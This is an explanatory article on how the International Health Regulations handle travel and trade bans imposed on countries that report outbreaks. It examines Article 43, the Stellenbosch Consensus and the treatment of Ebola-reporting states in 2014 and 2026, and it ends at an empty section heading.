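# Travel and trade restrictions that punish countries for reporting outbreaks

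## What must countries report, and what were they promised in return?

Governments often respond to outbreaks of infectious disease abroad by restricting travel and trade. When a country announces that it has Ebola or a new strain of influenza, other governments may impose an entry ban, refusing to admit people who come from that country or have recently been there. They may also suspend flights or block the country's exports. Whether or not these measures slow the disease, they are costly for the country that reported it. This cost is a penalty for disclosure, even if nobody intends it as punishment, because the country incurs it by reporting. A government that expects the penalty has a reason to report late or not at all, which deprives other countries of warning.

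The main international law on the subject is the International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules on how states report and respond to disease that may cross borders. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, administers them. WHO's constitution lets its assembly of member states, the World Health Assembly, adopt such rules by majority vote. The rules then bind every member that does not object before a deadline. By the end of 2025, 197 states had become parties to the IHR ("States Parties"). The Assembly last amended the IHR in 2024. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected those amendments, so the earlier wording still applies to them for now. Seven of the eleven rejected the amendments only until their parliaments approve them.

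### The bargain since 1851

The rules began as a response to cholera. At the first international sanitary conference, in 1851, governments tried to reconcile open trade routes with protection against the disease. The legal scholar David Fidler calls the system that followed the "classical regime". It rests on two principles, which *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* (Bates, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes as a compact between states: a state with an outbreak notifies the others early, and the others do not impose excessive restrictions on its travel and trade. A warning is most useful to countries that do not yet have the disease, but the country that gives it risks losing travel and trade. The promise of restraint is meant to limit those losses enough that countries will still report outbreaks.

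European powers and other states wrote versions of this exchange into a series of agreements between 1851 and 1944, mostly on quarantine against cholera, plague and yellow fever. The World Health Assembly replaced them with a single set of regulations in 1951, then revised these in 1969 and gave them their present name. Critics of the 1969 version complained that states continued to apply health measures well beyond what the rules prescribed, according to *The Stellenbosch Consensus on Legal National Responses to Public Health Risks* (Habibi, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020).

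The 1969 rules also failed to ensure that states reported outbreaks. Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, judge that the rules had lost their effectiveness by the mid-1990s, if not earlier. After the eradication of smallpox they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so a state did not have to report an Ebola outbreak. WHO could use only information that governments supplied, so a government could prevent it from speaking about an outbreak by not reporting it. Governments also failed to report the diseases that the rules did cover, which Baker and Fidler attribute partly to fear of the political and economic consequences. Poor reporting and excessive measures probably reinforced each other, since states that expected such measures had less reason to report outbreaks, and other states had more reason to overreact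 if they distrusted official reports.

### What the 2005 revision changed

The Assembly began revising the IHR in 1995. The 2003 epidemic of SARS, a new and often severe respiratory disease that China was slow to report, sped up the work. The Assembly adopted the new IHR in May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007. Article 2 keeps both halves of the old bargain by defining the rules' purpose as controlling the international spread of disease while avoiding "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade".

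The duty to report is now much wider and covers any event that might become an international emergency, whatever the disease and whether its origin is natural, accidental or deliberate. States also had to build the capacity to detect such events by 2012, with possible extensions to 2016.

WHO gained the power to act on unofficial reports. Under Article 9 it may consider information from any source, including the press, charities and other governments. It must first assess the report and ask the government concerned to verify it. The government then has 24 hours to reply with whatever it knows. If the government turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it has with other states. States must also tell WHO, as far as practicable within 24 hours, about risks they discover outside their own territory, for example when a sick traveller arrives. Journalists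 or other governments may therefore alert WHO to an outbreak that a government is hiding.

A government that comes forward gets some confidentiality in exchange. Under Article 11, WHO may use a notification to verify and assess the event and to offer help, but may not make the information generally available to other states until one of several conditions holds:

- WHO has declared an international emergency.
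- WHO has confirmed that the infection has spread across borders.
- There is evidence that control measures are unlikely to work, or that the state lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- The movement of travellers or goods that may carry the infection calls for international control measures at once.

WHO must consult the state before releasing anything. It first posts information for governments, then uses separate criteria to decide whether to issue a public notice. According to *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally*, these criteria include whether the event is already public knowledge and whether the country needs help from abroad.

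This protection covers only what a state volunteers. Article 9 requires WHO to make information from unofficial sources available to States Parties. A government therefore has somewhat more control over news it reports than over news that leaks, which gives it a modest incentive to report. The incentive is weakest for the most dangerous outbreaks, because they are likely to meet a condition for releasing the information within days.

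### One outbreak through the system

The Ebola epidemic that the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared in May 2026 shows how the procedure works. WHO (2026) dated the first alert to 5 May in its first notice on the outbreak. An unknown illness was killing people around Mongbwalu, a mining area in the north-eastern province of Ituri, and four health workers had died within four days. The provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with a standard Ebola kit, and all were negative because the kit cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, the rare species of Ebola virus that caused the outbreak. The national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May, and the government declared the outbreak the same day.

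By then the virus had been spreading for some time. The first patient investigators identified, a health worker, fell ill around 24 April. WHO called the delay a four-week detection gap, although the dates it gave are about three weeks apart. The true gap was probably much longer. Jean-Michel Bos of Deutsche Welle, writing in allAfrica's *Congo-Brazzaville* (2026), cites a Red Cross report of widespread fear in Mongbwalu after a series of deaths starting on 30 March. Bos also cites WHO's regional director, who said genome sequencing suggested the outbreak began as early as February. Clinicians had mistaken several early infections for malaria or typhus.

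All this suggests missed diagnoses more than concealment. It also shows a limit of the law, whose deadlines start only when someone recognises that something is wrong. Local health workers must then pass information upwards immediately. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 to notify WHO, if notification is required, through a designated office called the National IHR Focal Point. Baker and Fidler expected the speed of reporting to depend more on local and intermediate levels than on the final step from the capital to WHO, and this was the case in Ituri.

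The assessment itself follows Annex 2 of the IHR, a flowchart that WHO calls the decision instrument. Four diseases skip it: a single case of smallpox, polio from wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza is always notifiable. Ebola is on a second list, of diseases that a state must always put through the flowchart. The flowchart has four questions, which *Global Public Health Security* sets out in full, and two "yes" answers are enough to require notification. The facts known by 15 May would have answered them roughly as follows:

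1. *Is the public health impact of the event serious?* Yes. The DRC had 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths.
2. *Is the event unusual or unexpected?* Yes. Health workers were dying in a cluster, and the species was one that the DRC had last reported in 2012.
3. *Is there a significant risk of international spread?* Yes. Ituri borders Uganda and South Sudan, and Uganda confirmed an imported case that day.
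4. *Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?* Yes. The guidance in Annex 2 counts it as enough that similar events led to restrictions in the past, as Ebola did in 2014.

The fourth question makes the likelihood of restrictions a ground for reporting. Under the two-answer rule, a state must notify WHO of a serious outbreak if other countries are likely to respond with restrictions, even if the outbreak is neither unusual nor likely to cross a border. A government that worries about an export ban therefore already has one of the two yes answers that create a legal duty to report. The question also suggests that the drafters did not expect countries always to keep the promise of restraint, since otherwise they would have had little need for the question.

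Baker and Fidler describe an early test of how well the four questions identify the right events. Investigators in the United Kingdom applied a 2004 draft of the flowchart to 30 events that had appeared in the surveillance bulletin for England and Wales during 2003. Twelve came out as reportable, including every event the investigators considered a potential international emergency. This is reassuring about the questions, but the investigators were looking back at published events and had nothing to lose by answering "yes". A health ministry in the first days of an outbreak has less information and much more to lose.

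The DRC's formal notification seems to have lagged behind events. When WHO published its first notice, it was still following up with the focal points of the DRC and Uganda on the official notification. The delay made little practical difference, because WHO had known of the illness since 5 May and both governments had announced their cases publicly, which left little information for Article 11 to protect. Even if the DRC had said nothing, Uganda would have had to report the patient in Kampala.

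### The emergency declaration and WHO's advice

WHO next had to decide whether the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alert under the IHR. A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. WHO's Director-General, currently Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, makes the decision and must consult the affected state, which has no veto. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, an Emergency Committee of outside experts gives its view and the Director-General decides.

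Tedros declared the PHEIC on 17 May, two days after the laboratory result. In his statement, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), he explained how the event met each part of the definition. It was extraordinary because the outbreak was probably far larger than reported and no approved vaccine or treatment existed for this virus. The virus had already reached Uganda, and containing it would take international help. He also thanked both governments for their frankness about the risk to others. In remarks that WHO (2026) published three days later, he said that no Director-General had previously declared a PHEIC before convening the Emergency Committee. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him that the event was a PHEIC but not a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert that the 2024 amendments introduced.

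A PHEIC allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to states on how to respond, including on travel and trade. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The Director-General must consider whether a less restrictive measure would protect people equally well when drafting them. WHO may recommend refusing entry, at least to people who are infected or may have been exposed, so the IHR do not rule out restrictions in principle.

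In this case, WHO told all other states on 17 May not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade. The temporary recommendations of 22 May, in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), were worded less firmly: "at the time" of issue, WHO did not recommend suspending flights from the affected countries or denying entry to travellers from them. WHO gave most of the work at borders to the DRC and Uganda, asking them to screen every departing traveller with a questionnaire and a temperature check, and to stop patients and their contacts from travelling abroad except for medical evacuation. It asked other states to inform travellers, prepare to handle sick arrivals and report any travel measures they adopted to WHO.

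The advice on travel changed little as the epidemic grew. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the DRC by 17 November. The Director-General kept the PHEIC in place on 18 November. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reported that the updated recommendations were still meant to avoid unnecessary interference with flights and international traffic.

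In this bargain, the duty to report has more legal force than the promise of restraint. Notification has deadlines, and WHO can use other sources when a government stays silent. Restraint depends much more on advice that states may decline to follow, and WHO has no comparable way around a government that closes its border. A state that goes further than WHO recommends does not automatically breach the IHR, because Article 43 permits additional measures under certain conditions. Bates and colleagues argue that states have rarely, if ever, upheld the compact. They cite Mexico, which promptly reported the new H1N1 influenza in 2009, after which 20 countries banned its pork. They also point out that the states expected to report are often poor, while those most likely to impose restrictions are often rich, so the same countries tend to be harmed each time.

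## What does Article 43 allow beyond WHO's advice?

An additional health measure is one that goes beyond WHO's recommendations, such as a travel ban that WHO has advised against. Lawyers disagree about how often the conditions in Article 43 allow such measures. Habibi and colleagues found that no court or tribunal had interpreted the article as of 2020.

Suppose WHO has declared a PHEIC over a disease that, like Ebola, spreads through contact with people who are already ill. Symptoms take up to 21 days to appear. A country outside the main outbreak finds the disease in two travellers who have just arrived, isolates them and promptly reports both cases. There is no sign of local spread, and WHO advises other states to screen travellers but not to refuse them entry. Another government then imposes a 30-day entry ban on everyone who has recently been in the reporting country.

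### The conditions, applied to a 30-day ban

Paragraph 1 covers measures that achieve at least the same health protection as WHO's recommendations. It also covers certain measures that other articles normally prohibit, such as requiring vaccination as a condition of entry. An entry ban is not among those, so it has to protect health at least as well as WHO's advice would. It plausibly does, as the banning government would argue, because infected people who never arrive cannot infect anyone there. But this is not certain, because some infected travellers will come by another route or hide where they have been, and any citizens exempt from the ban can carry the virus as easily as foreigners.

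The same paragraph sets a condition that is harder to meet. The measure must not restrict traffic more, or intrude on people more, than "reasonably available alternatives that would achieve the appropriate level of health protection". Here, border officials could instead question arriving passengers and take their temperatures, and health workers could telephone them daily for 21 days. Or the government could refuse entry only to people who had contact with the two patients, whom the reporting country has probably traced already.

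Whether these alternatives are good enough depends on what level of protection is "appropriate", which the IHR do not define. If a government may choose zero risk, the ban passes, because no form of screening can achieve that. If the level must bear some relation to the danger, the ban very likely fails, because two isolated patients pose little danger to anyone abroad. *Revisiting the Legality of Travel Restrictions under International Law during COVID-19* (Forman and Habibi, 2022) concludes that the IHR leave the level largely to each state, but that a measure cannot comply if it offers no protection or makes the crisis worse.

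The measure must also comply with the state's own law, its other international obligations and the rest of the IHR. Article 42, for instance, requires states to apply health measures without discrimination. A ban on the reporting country's nationals, including those who have lived elsewhere for years, would be much harder to defend than a ban on people who have recently been in that country.

Paragraph 2 requires a government to base its decision on scientific principles, the available scientific evidence of a risk to health and any specific advice from WHO. Where the evidence is insufficient, it may use other available information, including from WHO and other international bodies. The government must meet all of these requirements, but basing a decision on WHO's advice is a weaker duty than following it. A health ministry might satisfy paragraph 2 if it estimated the chance of an infected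 traveller arriving, compared a ban with screening and explained why it disagreed with WHO. A minister who announced a ban a few hours after the report, without any assessment, would breach it. Forman and Habibi note that the permitted grounds do not include public opinion, press coverage or political considerations.

Paragraphs 3 and 5 apply to any measure that significantly interferes with international traffic. This generally means refusing entry or departure to travellers or goods, or delaying them for more than 24 hours, so the imagined ban qualifies. The government must inform WHO within 48 hours of starting the ban and supply its public health rationale with the relevant science, which WHO shares with other states. The reporting country has no right to advance warning and may well learn of the ban from the news.

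It is unclear how good the rationale has to be. A September 2004 draft required "scientific justifications" on request, but by January 2005 the negotiators had changed this to a "public health rationale". Habibi and colleagues suspect the negotiators wanted to lighten the burden, since a justification has to show that a measure is right, while a rationale only has to explain it. They still think a rationale must rest on the evidence that paragraph 2 requires, because the duty to give one would otherwise achieve very little.

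The remaining paragraphs deal with what happens afterwards, and they are weak:

- **Reconsideration (paragraph 4).** After assessing the rationale, WHO may request that the government reconsider. The government has no duty to agree.
- **Review (paragraph 6).** The government must review the measure within three months. A 30-day ban would have ended two months before that deadline, and the IHR do not specify whether a renewed ban counts as a new measure with a new deadline.
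- **Consultation (paragraph 7).** The reporting country may ask the banning government to consult with it, in order to clarify the science and look for a solution that both accept. There is no timetable, and the ban stays in force in the meantime.

A government that skipped the assessment or missed the 48-hour deadline would therefore be in clear breach. It is much less clear whether a government that met both requirements could keep the ban.

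### The Stellenbosch Consensus

The most thorough attempt to settle the question is the Stellenbosch Consensus, which Habibi and colleagues published in 2020. The organisers found twenty independent international lawyers who devoted at least half of their scholarly work to global health and had recently published on it. Fourteen of them came to a three-day conference in Stellenbosch, South Africa, in April 2019.

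The group applied the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the standard guide to interpreting international agreements. Under these rules, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the agreement's purpose, then considers how the parties have applied the agreement and what other international law binds them. Negotiating records can help confirm the result.

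State practice was of little use. The committee that reviewed the IHR found that during the 2009 influenza pandemic, no state volunteered the required rationale for its additional measures, and few supplied one even when WHO asked. The group nevertheless concluded that most states follow most of Article 43 most of the time. This seems generous about the reporting duties, but it is fairer as a description of the many states that impose no serious restrictions.

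Other areas of law were more helpful. Human rights law permits limits on freedom of movement only if they are necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on food safety and on animal and plant disease share much of Article 43's language, which WTO judges have interpreted. Their decisions do not bind anyone under the IHR, but the group borrowed several ideas from them. A measure must be rationally related to the evidence. The evidence may come from a minority of scientists, as long as it amounts to more than opinion. The state may err on the side of caution, but it must carry out a real assessment of the risk.

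On this reading the imagined ban would almost certainly be unlawful, because screening was available and WHO had advised against a ban. Habibi and colleagues used the same reasoning to find that the 2009 bans on North American pork breached paragraph 2, since WHO and three other international bodies had stated that pork products could not transmit the virus. They also rejected Canada's visa restrictions during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, partly because Canadian citizens were exempt, but thought that the airport screening the United States used instead was probably lawful.

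During the 2009 pandemic, China quarantined about 70 Mexican tourists, whether or not they had been exposed to the virus. It formally apologised to Mexico after international criticism and a request from WHO for its reasons. This is the group's most encouraging example because it suggests that pressure can sometimes work, though the tourists had already been through the quarantine.

The consensus also deals with airlines, whose decisions can isolate a country as effectively as a government's. Article 43 binds states, so an airline that stops flying to the reporting country because passengers cancel or crews refuse to go does not breach it. Habibi and colleagues drew on the general law of state responsibility to identify when a government must answer for the airline:

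- The law of the state gives the airline some governmental authority, for example over immigration control or quarantine, and the airline is using that authority. The state is then responsible even if it gave no specific instruction.
- The airline acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. State ownership alone is not enough.
- The state acknowledges the airline's conduct and adopts it as its own.

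Article 43's conditions apply when a government orders its national carrier to suspend flights, but not when the carrier suspends them for commercial reasons. The harm to the country that reported the outbreak may be the same in both cases, so a substantial part of the penalty for reporting can fall outside the IHR.

The consensus deserves weight because it is detailed, but it is the view of a small group of specialists and has no official standing. The selection criteria also favoured people who work closely with global health institutions. Trade or immigration lawyers might have concluded that governments have more latitude.

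### Readings that leave states more room

Other scholars give governments more latitude. Forman and Habibi, who took part in the Stellenbosch project, summarise the main arguments against their own position. Caroline Foster argues that Article 43 leaves states a margin of judgement, in keeping with the sovereign rights that the IHR recognise elsewhere. Pedro Villarreal thinks the article's wording is so abstract that its obligations depend heavily on circumstances. Barbara von Tigerstrom and Kumanan Wilson argue that some COVID-19 travel restrictions were easier to justify than others, depending on their design and on whether the country had the capacity for less restrictive measures.

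The point about capacity seems right, because an alternative is only "reasonably available" if the country can carry it out. A poor state with few laboratories or isolation beds may be unable to follow up thousands of travellers. But this argument gives rich states little justification for restrictions, and Bates and colleagues observed that rich states are often the ones that impose them.

The case for letting governments go beyond WHO's advice is strongest when there is little evidence. Suppose the two patients in the imagined case instead have an unknown respiratory virus, and nobody knows yet whether people without symptoms spread it. Temperature checks might miss most infected travellers. Paragraph 2 lets a government act on available information when scientific evidence is insufficient. A ban of a few weeks while laboratories study the virus would be much easier to defend than a ban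 over a disease that doctors know well.

How far Article 43 lets countries go beyond WHO's advice depends on the status of precaution, the idea that a government may act against a serious threat before the science is settled. The IHR do not mention precaution. Forman and Habibi think the IHR's definition of scientific evidence tends to exclude it, though they accept that states may have legitimate reasons to act on incomplete evidence. WTO rulings have both limited and supported precaution. When the European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, invoked it to defend their restrictions on hormone-treated meat, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that they still had to assess the risk. But it also recognised that governments may set their own level of protection. In a case about asbestos, it added that the more vital the objective, the easier it is to accept a measure as necessary.

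WHO's advice, which Article 43 makes part of the legal test, has also changed. In January 2020 WHO recommended against travel restrictions over COVID-19. By the end of February it accepted that they might have a public health rationale at the beginning of an outbreak, if they were short and proportionate. In July 2021 it advised countries that could not otherwise cope with new variants to "adopt a precautionary approach" and restrict travel more strictly for a limited time. In January 2022, after many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa over Omicron, it called for an end to restrictions. Forman and Habibi conclude that what counts as the least restrictive measure will change with the outbreak and with what is known about it. Because the same ban could be defensible in one month and unlawful in another, it is hard for a country to predict how other countries may lawfully treat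 it if it reports an outbreak.

This uncertainty may be deliberate. In *Legal compliance is not enough*, Worsnop, Kamradt-Scott and colleagues point out that states that disagree often write vague agreements so that each can pursue its own interests later. In 2005, governments would not accept precise wording that committed them to follow WHO's recommendations. All 194 WHO members adopted some form of travel or trade restriction during COVID-19, and Worsnop and colleagues think that a majority may still have complied with the letter of the IHR. Most gave WHO a rationale, at least for their early measures. This seems to conflict with a report, cited by Habibi and colleagues, that more than two thirds of the states restricting travel early in the pandemic had failed to inform WHO. Both could be true if governments gave their rationale only after WHO contacted them.

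Article 43 applies to health measures, which the IHR define as procedures to prevent the spread of disease or contamination, so it doesn't cover some harmful measures, such as a ban on exporting masks and gowns to a country with an outbreak. Worsnop and colleagues therefore propose judging states by the purpose of the IHR, which is to control disease with as little disruption as possible. A ban aimed at one nationality looks wrong by that standard, regardless of the paperwork that accompanies it. So does a ban that spares other countries with similar levels of disease and travel. They concede that this test is also subjective, and that the evidence about which border measures work was too weak in 2020 to apply it with much confidence.

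### Why a breach carries no sanction

The IHR do not provide for fines, suspension of rights or compensation to the harmed country, even when a state clearly breaches Article 43. Under Article 56, states must first try to settle a dispute by negotiation, mediation or other peaceful means. If that fails, they may agree to refer it to WHO's Director-General. Arbitration is compulsory only if both states have accepted it. A government can therefore avoid an IHR ruling on its ban by not accepting arbitration.

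States may also use other tribunals where another agreement allows it. A country whose exports are blocked can bring a case at the WTO if it and the country blocking them are both members. But the WTO rules that resemble Article 43 concern goods, so they offer little help against an entry ban on people.

As of 2020, Habibi and colleagues had found no public record of any state using these procedures against an additional health measure. One reason is probably that a 30-day ban would end long before an arbitration could begin. A poor country fighting an outbreak may also hesitate to bring a case against a government whose aid or trade it needs.

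Governments chose to leave sanctions out of the IHR, and they have since had chances to add them. After the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic, an expert panel requested by WHO's governing board called for an examination of sanctions against states that impose unjustified measures. A United Nations panel suggested stronger review powers for WHO, and compensation where restrictions exceed its recommendations without adequate justification. The committee reviewing the IHR declined to recommend sanctions, noting that the negotiators of 2004 and 2005 had deliberately left them out and that international public health depends on cooperation. It proposed instead that WHO list on its website the measures that governments had failed to report, justify or review. The five-year plan that the World Health Assembly approved in 2018 to carry out the committee's recommendations did not explicitly include this list.

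A practical argument for the committee's position is that Article 43 relies on governments to report their own restrictions, and a government that expects a penalty for reporting has a reason to keep quiet. Entry bans discourage governments from reporting outbreaks in the same way. The problem is weaker for restrictions, however, because travellers, airlines and journalists notice a closed border almost at once.

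### What the 2024 amendments changed

Governments submitted more than 300 proposals in the negotiations that led to the 2024 amendments. Several aimed to make Article 43 less uncertain and give states less discretion. The amendments changed only paragraph 7 of the article, which covers consultation. A country affected by a restriction may now request a consultation either directly or through the Director-General, who may help the two sides consult. Whatever they share stays confidential unless they agree otherwise.

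This could help a small country that struggles to get an answer from a large one. Confidentiality might also make the government that imposed the ban more open about its reasons, including political ones. But embarrassment is one of the few consequences a government faces for an unjustified ban, and the reporting country now needs the other government's consent before it can publish what the consultation revealed.

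The United States and the European Union also wanted a body to press states to comply with the IHR. The WHO African Region favoured a gentler model, and the compromise in Article 54 bis is closer to that. It creates a committee of all States Parties that meets at least once every two years to share experience and promote cooperation. Under the article, the committee is "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and must work in a "non-punitive" way. It cannot order a government to lift a ban, but it may give governments a regular place to complain about restrictions. They lacked one before because the World Health Assembly has only a few hours a year for the IHR.

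### Which states the rules bind

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, but not for everyone. At the end of 2025 the position was as follows.

| States | Text of the IHR that applies |
|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands, the Philippines | The earlier text, until they complete their domestic approval and withdraw their rejections |
| Argentina, Israel, Italy, the United States | The earlier text, with no commitment to accept the amendments later |
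| Iran, New Zealand, Slovakia | The earlier text until 19 September 2026, then the amended text unless they rejected it by 19 March 2026 |
| All other States Parties | The amended text, in a few cases with reservations |

The 2024 amendments take effect later for Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia because they had refused a 2022 change that shortened the waiting period for amendments. Several other states, including France and South Africa, accepted the 2024 amendments but took an extra year to adjust their laws.

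The split makes little difference to Article 43, because both texts have the same conditions for an entry ban, the same 48-hour deadline and the same three-month review. A country can still ask Canada or the United States to consult about a ban, but it cannot rely on the Director-General's new role or the new confidentiality rule.

The United States is a special case because it has also left WHO, effective January 2026. Whether it is still a party to the IHR is open to argument, but the wording of the IHR suggests that it is. States outside WHO can be parties, as the Holy See and Liechtenstein are. Article 64 lets a party that is not a WHO member withdraw from the IHR with six months' notice, which would make little sense if parties had to be members. No clause ends a state's obligations because it has left WHO. On the other side, one could argue that a state that leaves WHO also leaves the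 IHR, because the IHR draw their authority from WHO's constitution. The American rejection of the 2024 amendments in July 2025 does not settle the question, because the United States was still a member then.

The better reading is therefore that the United States is not bound by the 2024 amendments but remains bound by the earlier text unless it separately withdraws from the IHR. Its notification and verification duties continue. If it bans travellers, it must still meet the conditions of Article 43, inform WHO within 48 hours and review the ban within three months.

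When the United States accepted the IHR, it reserved the right to carry out its obligations in line with its federal system, which leaves some of them to the governments of American states. It also declared its understanding that the IHR give private persons no rights they can enforce in court. On that view, a traveller whom the United States turned away could not rely on Article 43 before an American judge, and only another government could take up the complaint.

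## How were countries that reported Ebola treated in 2014 and 2026?

The two largest Ebola epidemics on record began in West Africa in 2013 and in the DRC in 2026. During both, WHO advised governments not to bar travellers from the affected countries, but some did so anyway. The first epidemic centred on Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and WHO had counted 28,602 cases and 11,301 deaths by January 2016. In the second, the DRC has had nearly all the cases, but Uganda is the clearer example of how governments treat a country that reports an outbreak. Uganda announced its first cases promptly and had its last one about five weeks later, yet several governments kept restrictions on it for months.

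### Who barred travellers in 2014

WHO declared the West African epidemic a PHEIC on 8 August 2014. It asked the affected countries to screen departing travellers for fever and to stop patients and their contacts from leaving. It advised other governments against general travel bans and did not recommend that they screen arriving passengers.

*Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) appears to be the first attempt to count the governments that went further than WHO recommended. In March and April 2015, Rhymer and Speare searched the web for the Ebola-related entry rules of all 196 States Parties, starting with government websites. Where these gave too little information, they tried travel and news websites and emailed embassies. They found usable information on 187 states and sorted these by how they treated foreigners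 who had recently been in a country with widespread transmission.

| Treatment of these foreigners | States | Share of the 187 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused entry | 43 | 23.0% |
| Required a medical certificate showing no Ebola infection | 8 | 4.3% |
| Imposed quarantine | 6 | 3.2% |
| Refused citizens of the affected countries but admitted other foreigners who had worked there | 1 | 0.5% |
| Imposed none of these measures | 129 | 69.0% |

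The 15 states in the three middle rows make up 8.0% of the whole sample. In their discussion, Rhymer and Speare call this a share of the states that allowed entry, but 15 of those 144 states would be 10.4%. Altogether, 58 states (31.0%) exceeded or disregarded WHO's advice, though they did not necessarily all break the law.

Some of the lesser restrictions were poorly designed. Afghanistan asked visa applicants for a recent doctor's certificate stating that they did not have Ebola. Rhymer and Speare point out that the usual laboratory test can miss the virus until the third day of symptoms, which may take 21 days to appear. A traveller could therefore get a genuine certificate and fall ill weeks later. Kazakhstan turned away citizens of the affected countries but admitted foreigners who had worked there, although a foreign nurse from an Ebola clinic was more likely to have been exposed to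 the virus than most citizens were.

Bans were most common in the Americas, where 15 of 35 countries imposed one, and in Africa, where 18 of 47 did. Romania was the only one of the 53 countries in WHO's European region to impose one. Only ten of the 43 bans came from high-income countries, although Bates and colleagues observe that the states imposing restrictions are often rich. Many of the bans came from small Caribbean or Pacific islands, or from African states that may have doubted they could contain an imported case. Counting states gives Nauru the same weight as Canada, but the most damaging bans were presumably those of countries that many West Africans visited or did business with.

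The count is also rough. It covers the rules governments announced, which border officials may not have applied consistently. The evidence for 17 of the 43 bans was a travel or news website or an embassy's email. The search took place seven months after the PHEIC began, when cases were falling and some governments had already relaxed their rules, so there were probably more bans at the peak.

### Canada's visa suspension

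Governments that imposed bans could cite real cases of travellers spreading Ebola. One man who flew from Liberia to Lagos started an outbreak that infected 19 other people in Nigeria. In September 2014, doctors in Dallas diagnosed Ebola in another man who had flown from Liberia to the United States, and two of his nurses caught the disease. In Spain, a health worker caught it while treating a missionary whom the government had brought home from Sierra Leone.

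Australia announced on 28 October that it would stop assessing visa applications from citizens of the affected countries. It later extended the restrictions to almost all foreigners who had recently been there, but said this was not a travel ban. Canada suspended visas three days after Australia's announcement. Rhymer and Speare counted both measures as bans, which seems fair, since most people who need a visa cannot enter without one.

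The legal scholars Ali Tejpar and Steven Hoffman concluded in 2017 that Canada's suspension breached the IHR. The Stellenbosch group later agreed, but Hoffman was one of its leading members, so the two judgements are not fully independent. The conclusion is still persuasive, partly because the United States relied on airport screening even though it had already had a patient and two local infections.

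Some governments tried to avoid Article 43, which applies only to health measures, by telling WHO that their measures were not "health-related". That description is hard to accept, because they introduced the rules in response to Ebola and aimed them only at places that had it.

### What the loss of flights did

Some airlines isolated the affected countries further by suspending flights. British Airways and Emirates were among those that did so in August 2014, while Brussels Airlines and Royal Air Maroc continued to fly. Health workers, protective clothing and laboratory supplies travelled on the same commercial routes as tourists and traders, so each cancellation made the epidemic response slower or more expensive. This also harmed the countries that hoped to keep the disease out.

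*The Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak in West Africa* (Olu, 2016) blames unnecessary and hurried travel restrictions for severe economic losses to businesses and governments. Olu worked for WHO, which had opposed the restrictions. The paper doesn't estimate how much they cost, which would be difficult because the epidemic would have damaged these economies even with every border open. It killed hundreds of health workers, disrupted hospitals and made people afraid to gather or travel.

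### The first weeks of the 2026 epidemic

Uganda reported two confirmed cases in Kampala on 15 and 16 May 2026. Both patients had travelled from the DRC, and there was no apparent link between them. When WHO's Director-General declared the PHEIC on 17 May, WHO advised against border closures and restrictions on travel and trade. It argued that such measures usually come from fear and have no basis in science, and that they push people towards informal crossings where nobody checks for disease. It added that they can damage local economies and make it harder to move staff and supplies. WHO also saw no need for countries outside the region to screen arriving passengers, and it asked governments to work with airlines to keep them from exceeding its advice.

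The next day, the United States banned entry by foreigners who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, although South Sudan had no cases. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, issued the order under a law often called Title 42, which lets it suspend the entry of people from places with certain diseases. The first version exempted citizens, permanent residents, members of the armed forces and government staff abroad, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CDC order under Title 42 imposes entry restrictions on certain noncitizens* (2026). The government also directed flights carrying exempt travellers from the three countries to selected airports for screening.

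On 22 May the US health department extended the ban to permanent residents, as CDC's *Update on Title 42 Order* (2026) announced. WHO issued its temporary recommendations against such bans the same day. Uganda still had only two confirmed cases then, and WHO knew of no infections among their contacts. WHO rated the risk as very high for the DRC, high for Uganda and low for countries outside the region.

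The American ban in 2026 came much faster than the measures of 2014. Australia announced its visa suspension almost twelve weeks after the 2014 PHEIC, when the epidemic had already reached several continents. The United States acted the day before the Emergency Committee met. An early ban has an advantage if bans work, since the virus may arrive before a late one. But the speed also meant that Uganda faced a ban three days after its first report, before anyone could tell whether the country would contain the disease.

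Canada, Jordan and Bahrain also imposed bans. The United Arab Emirates introduced entry measures against Ugandan nationals in June, and Qatar restricted travel and stopped issuing visas to Ugandans. Canada, Bahrain and Qatar were on Rhymer and Speare's list of countries that refused entry in 2014. The European Union refused to follow the United States, despite American pressure. The Dutch airline KLM cancelled flights. Article 43 restricts such cancellations only if a government is responsible for the decision.

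Uganda closed its border with the DRC, which had reported Ebola, while objecting to restrictions on itself. It had a stronger reason to close the border than distant countries did, because infected people were crossing it to seek treatment. But WHO had asked the two countries to screen travellers at crossings, and its warning about informal routes applies especially to a long land border.

Tedros visited an isolation centre in Kampala on 8 June and urged governments to reconsider their travel restrictions. He told journalists that Uganda was reporting openly and that the restrictions hurt its economy but did little against the disease, according to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026).

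### Uganda contained its outbreak, but the bans continued

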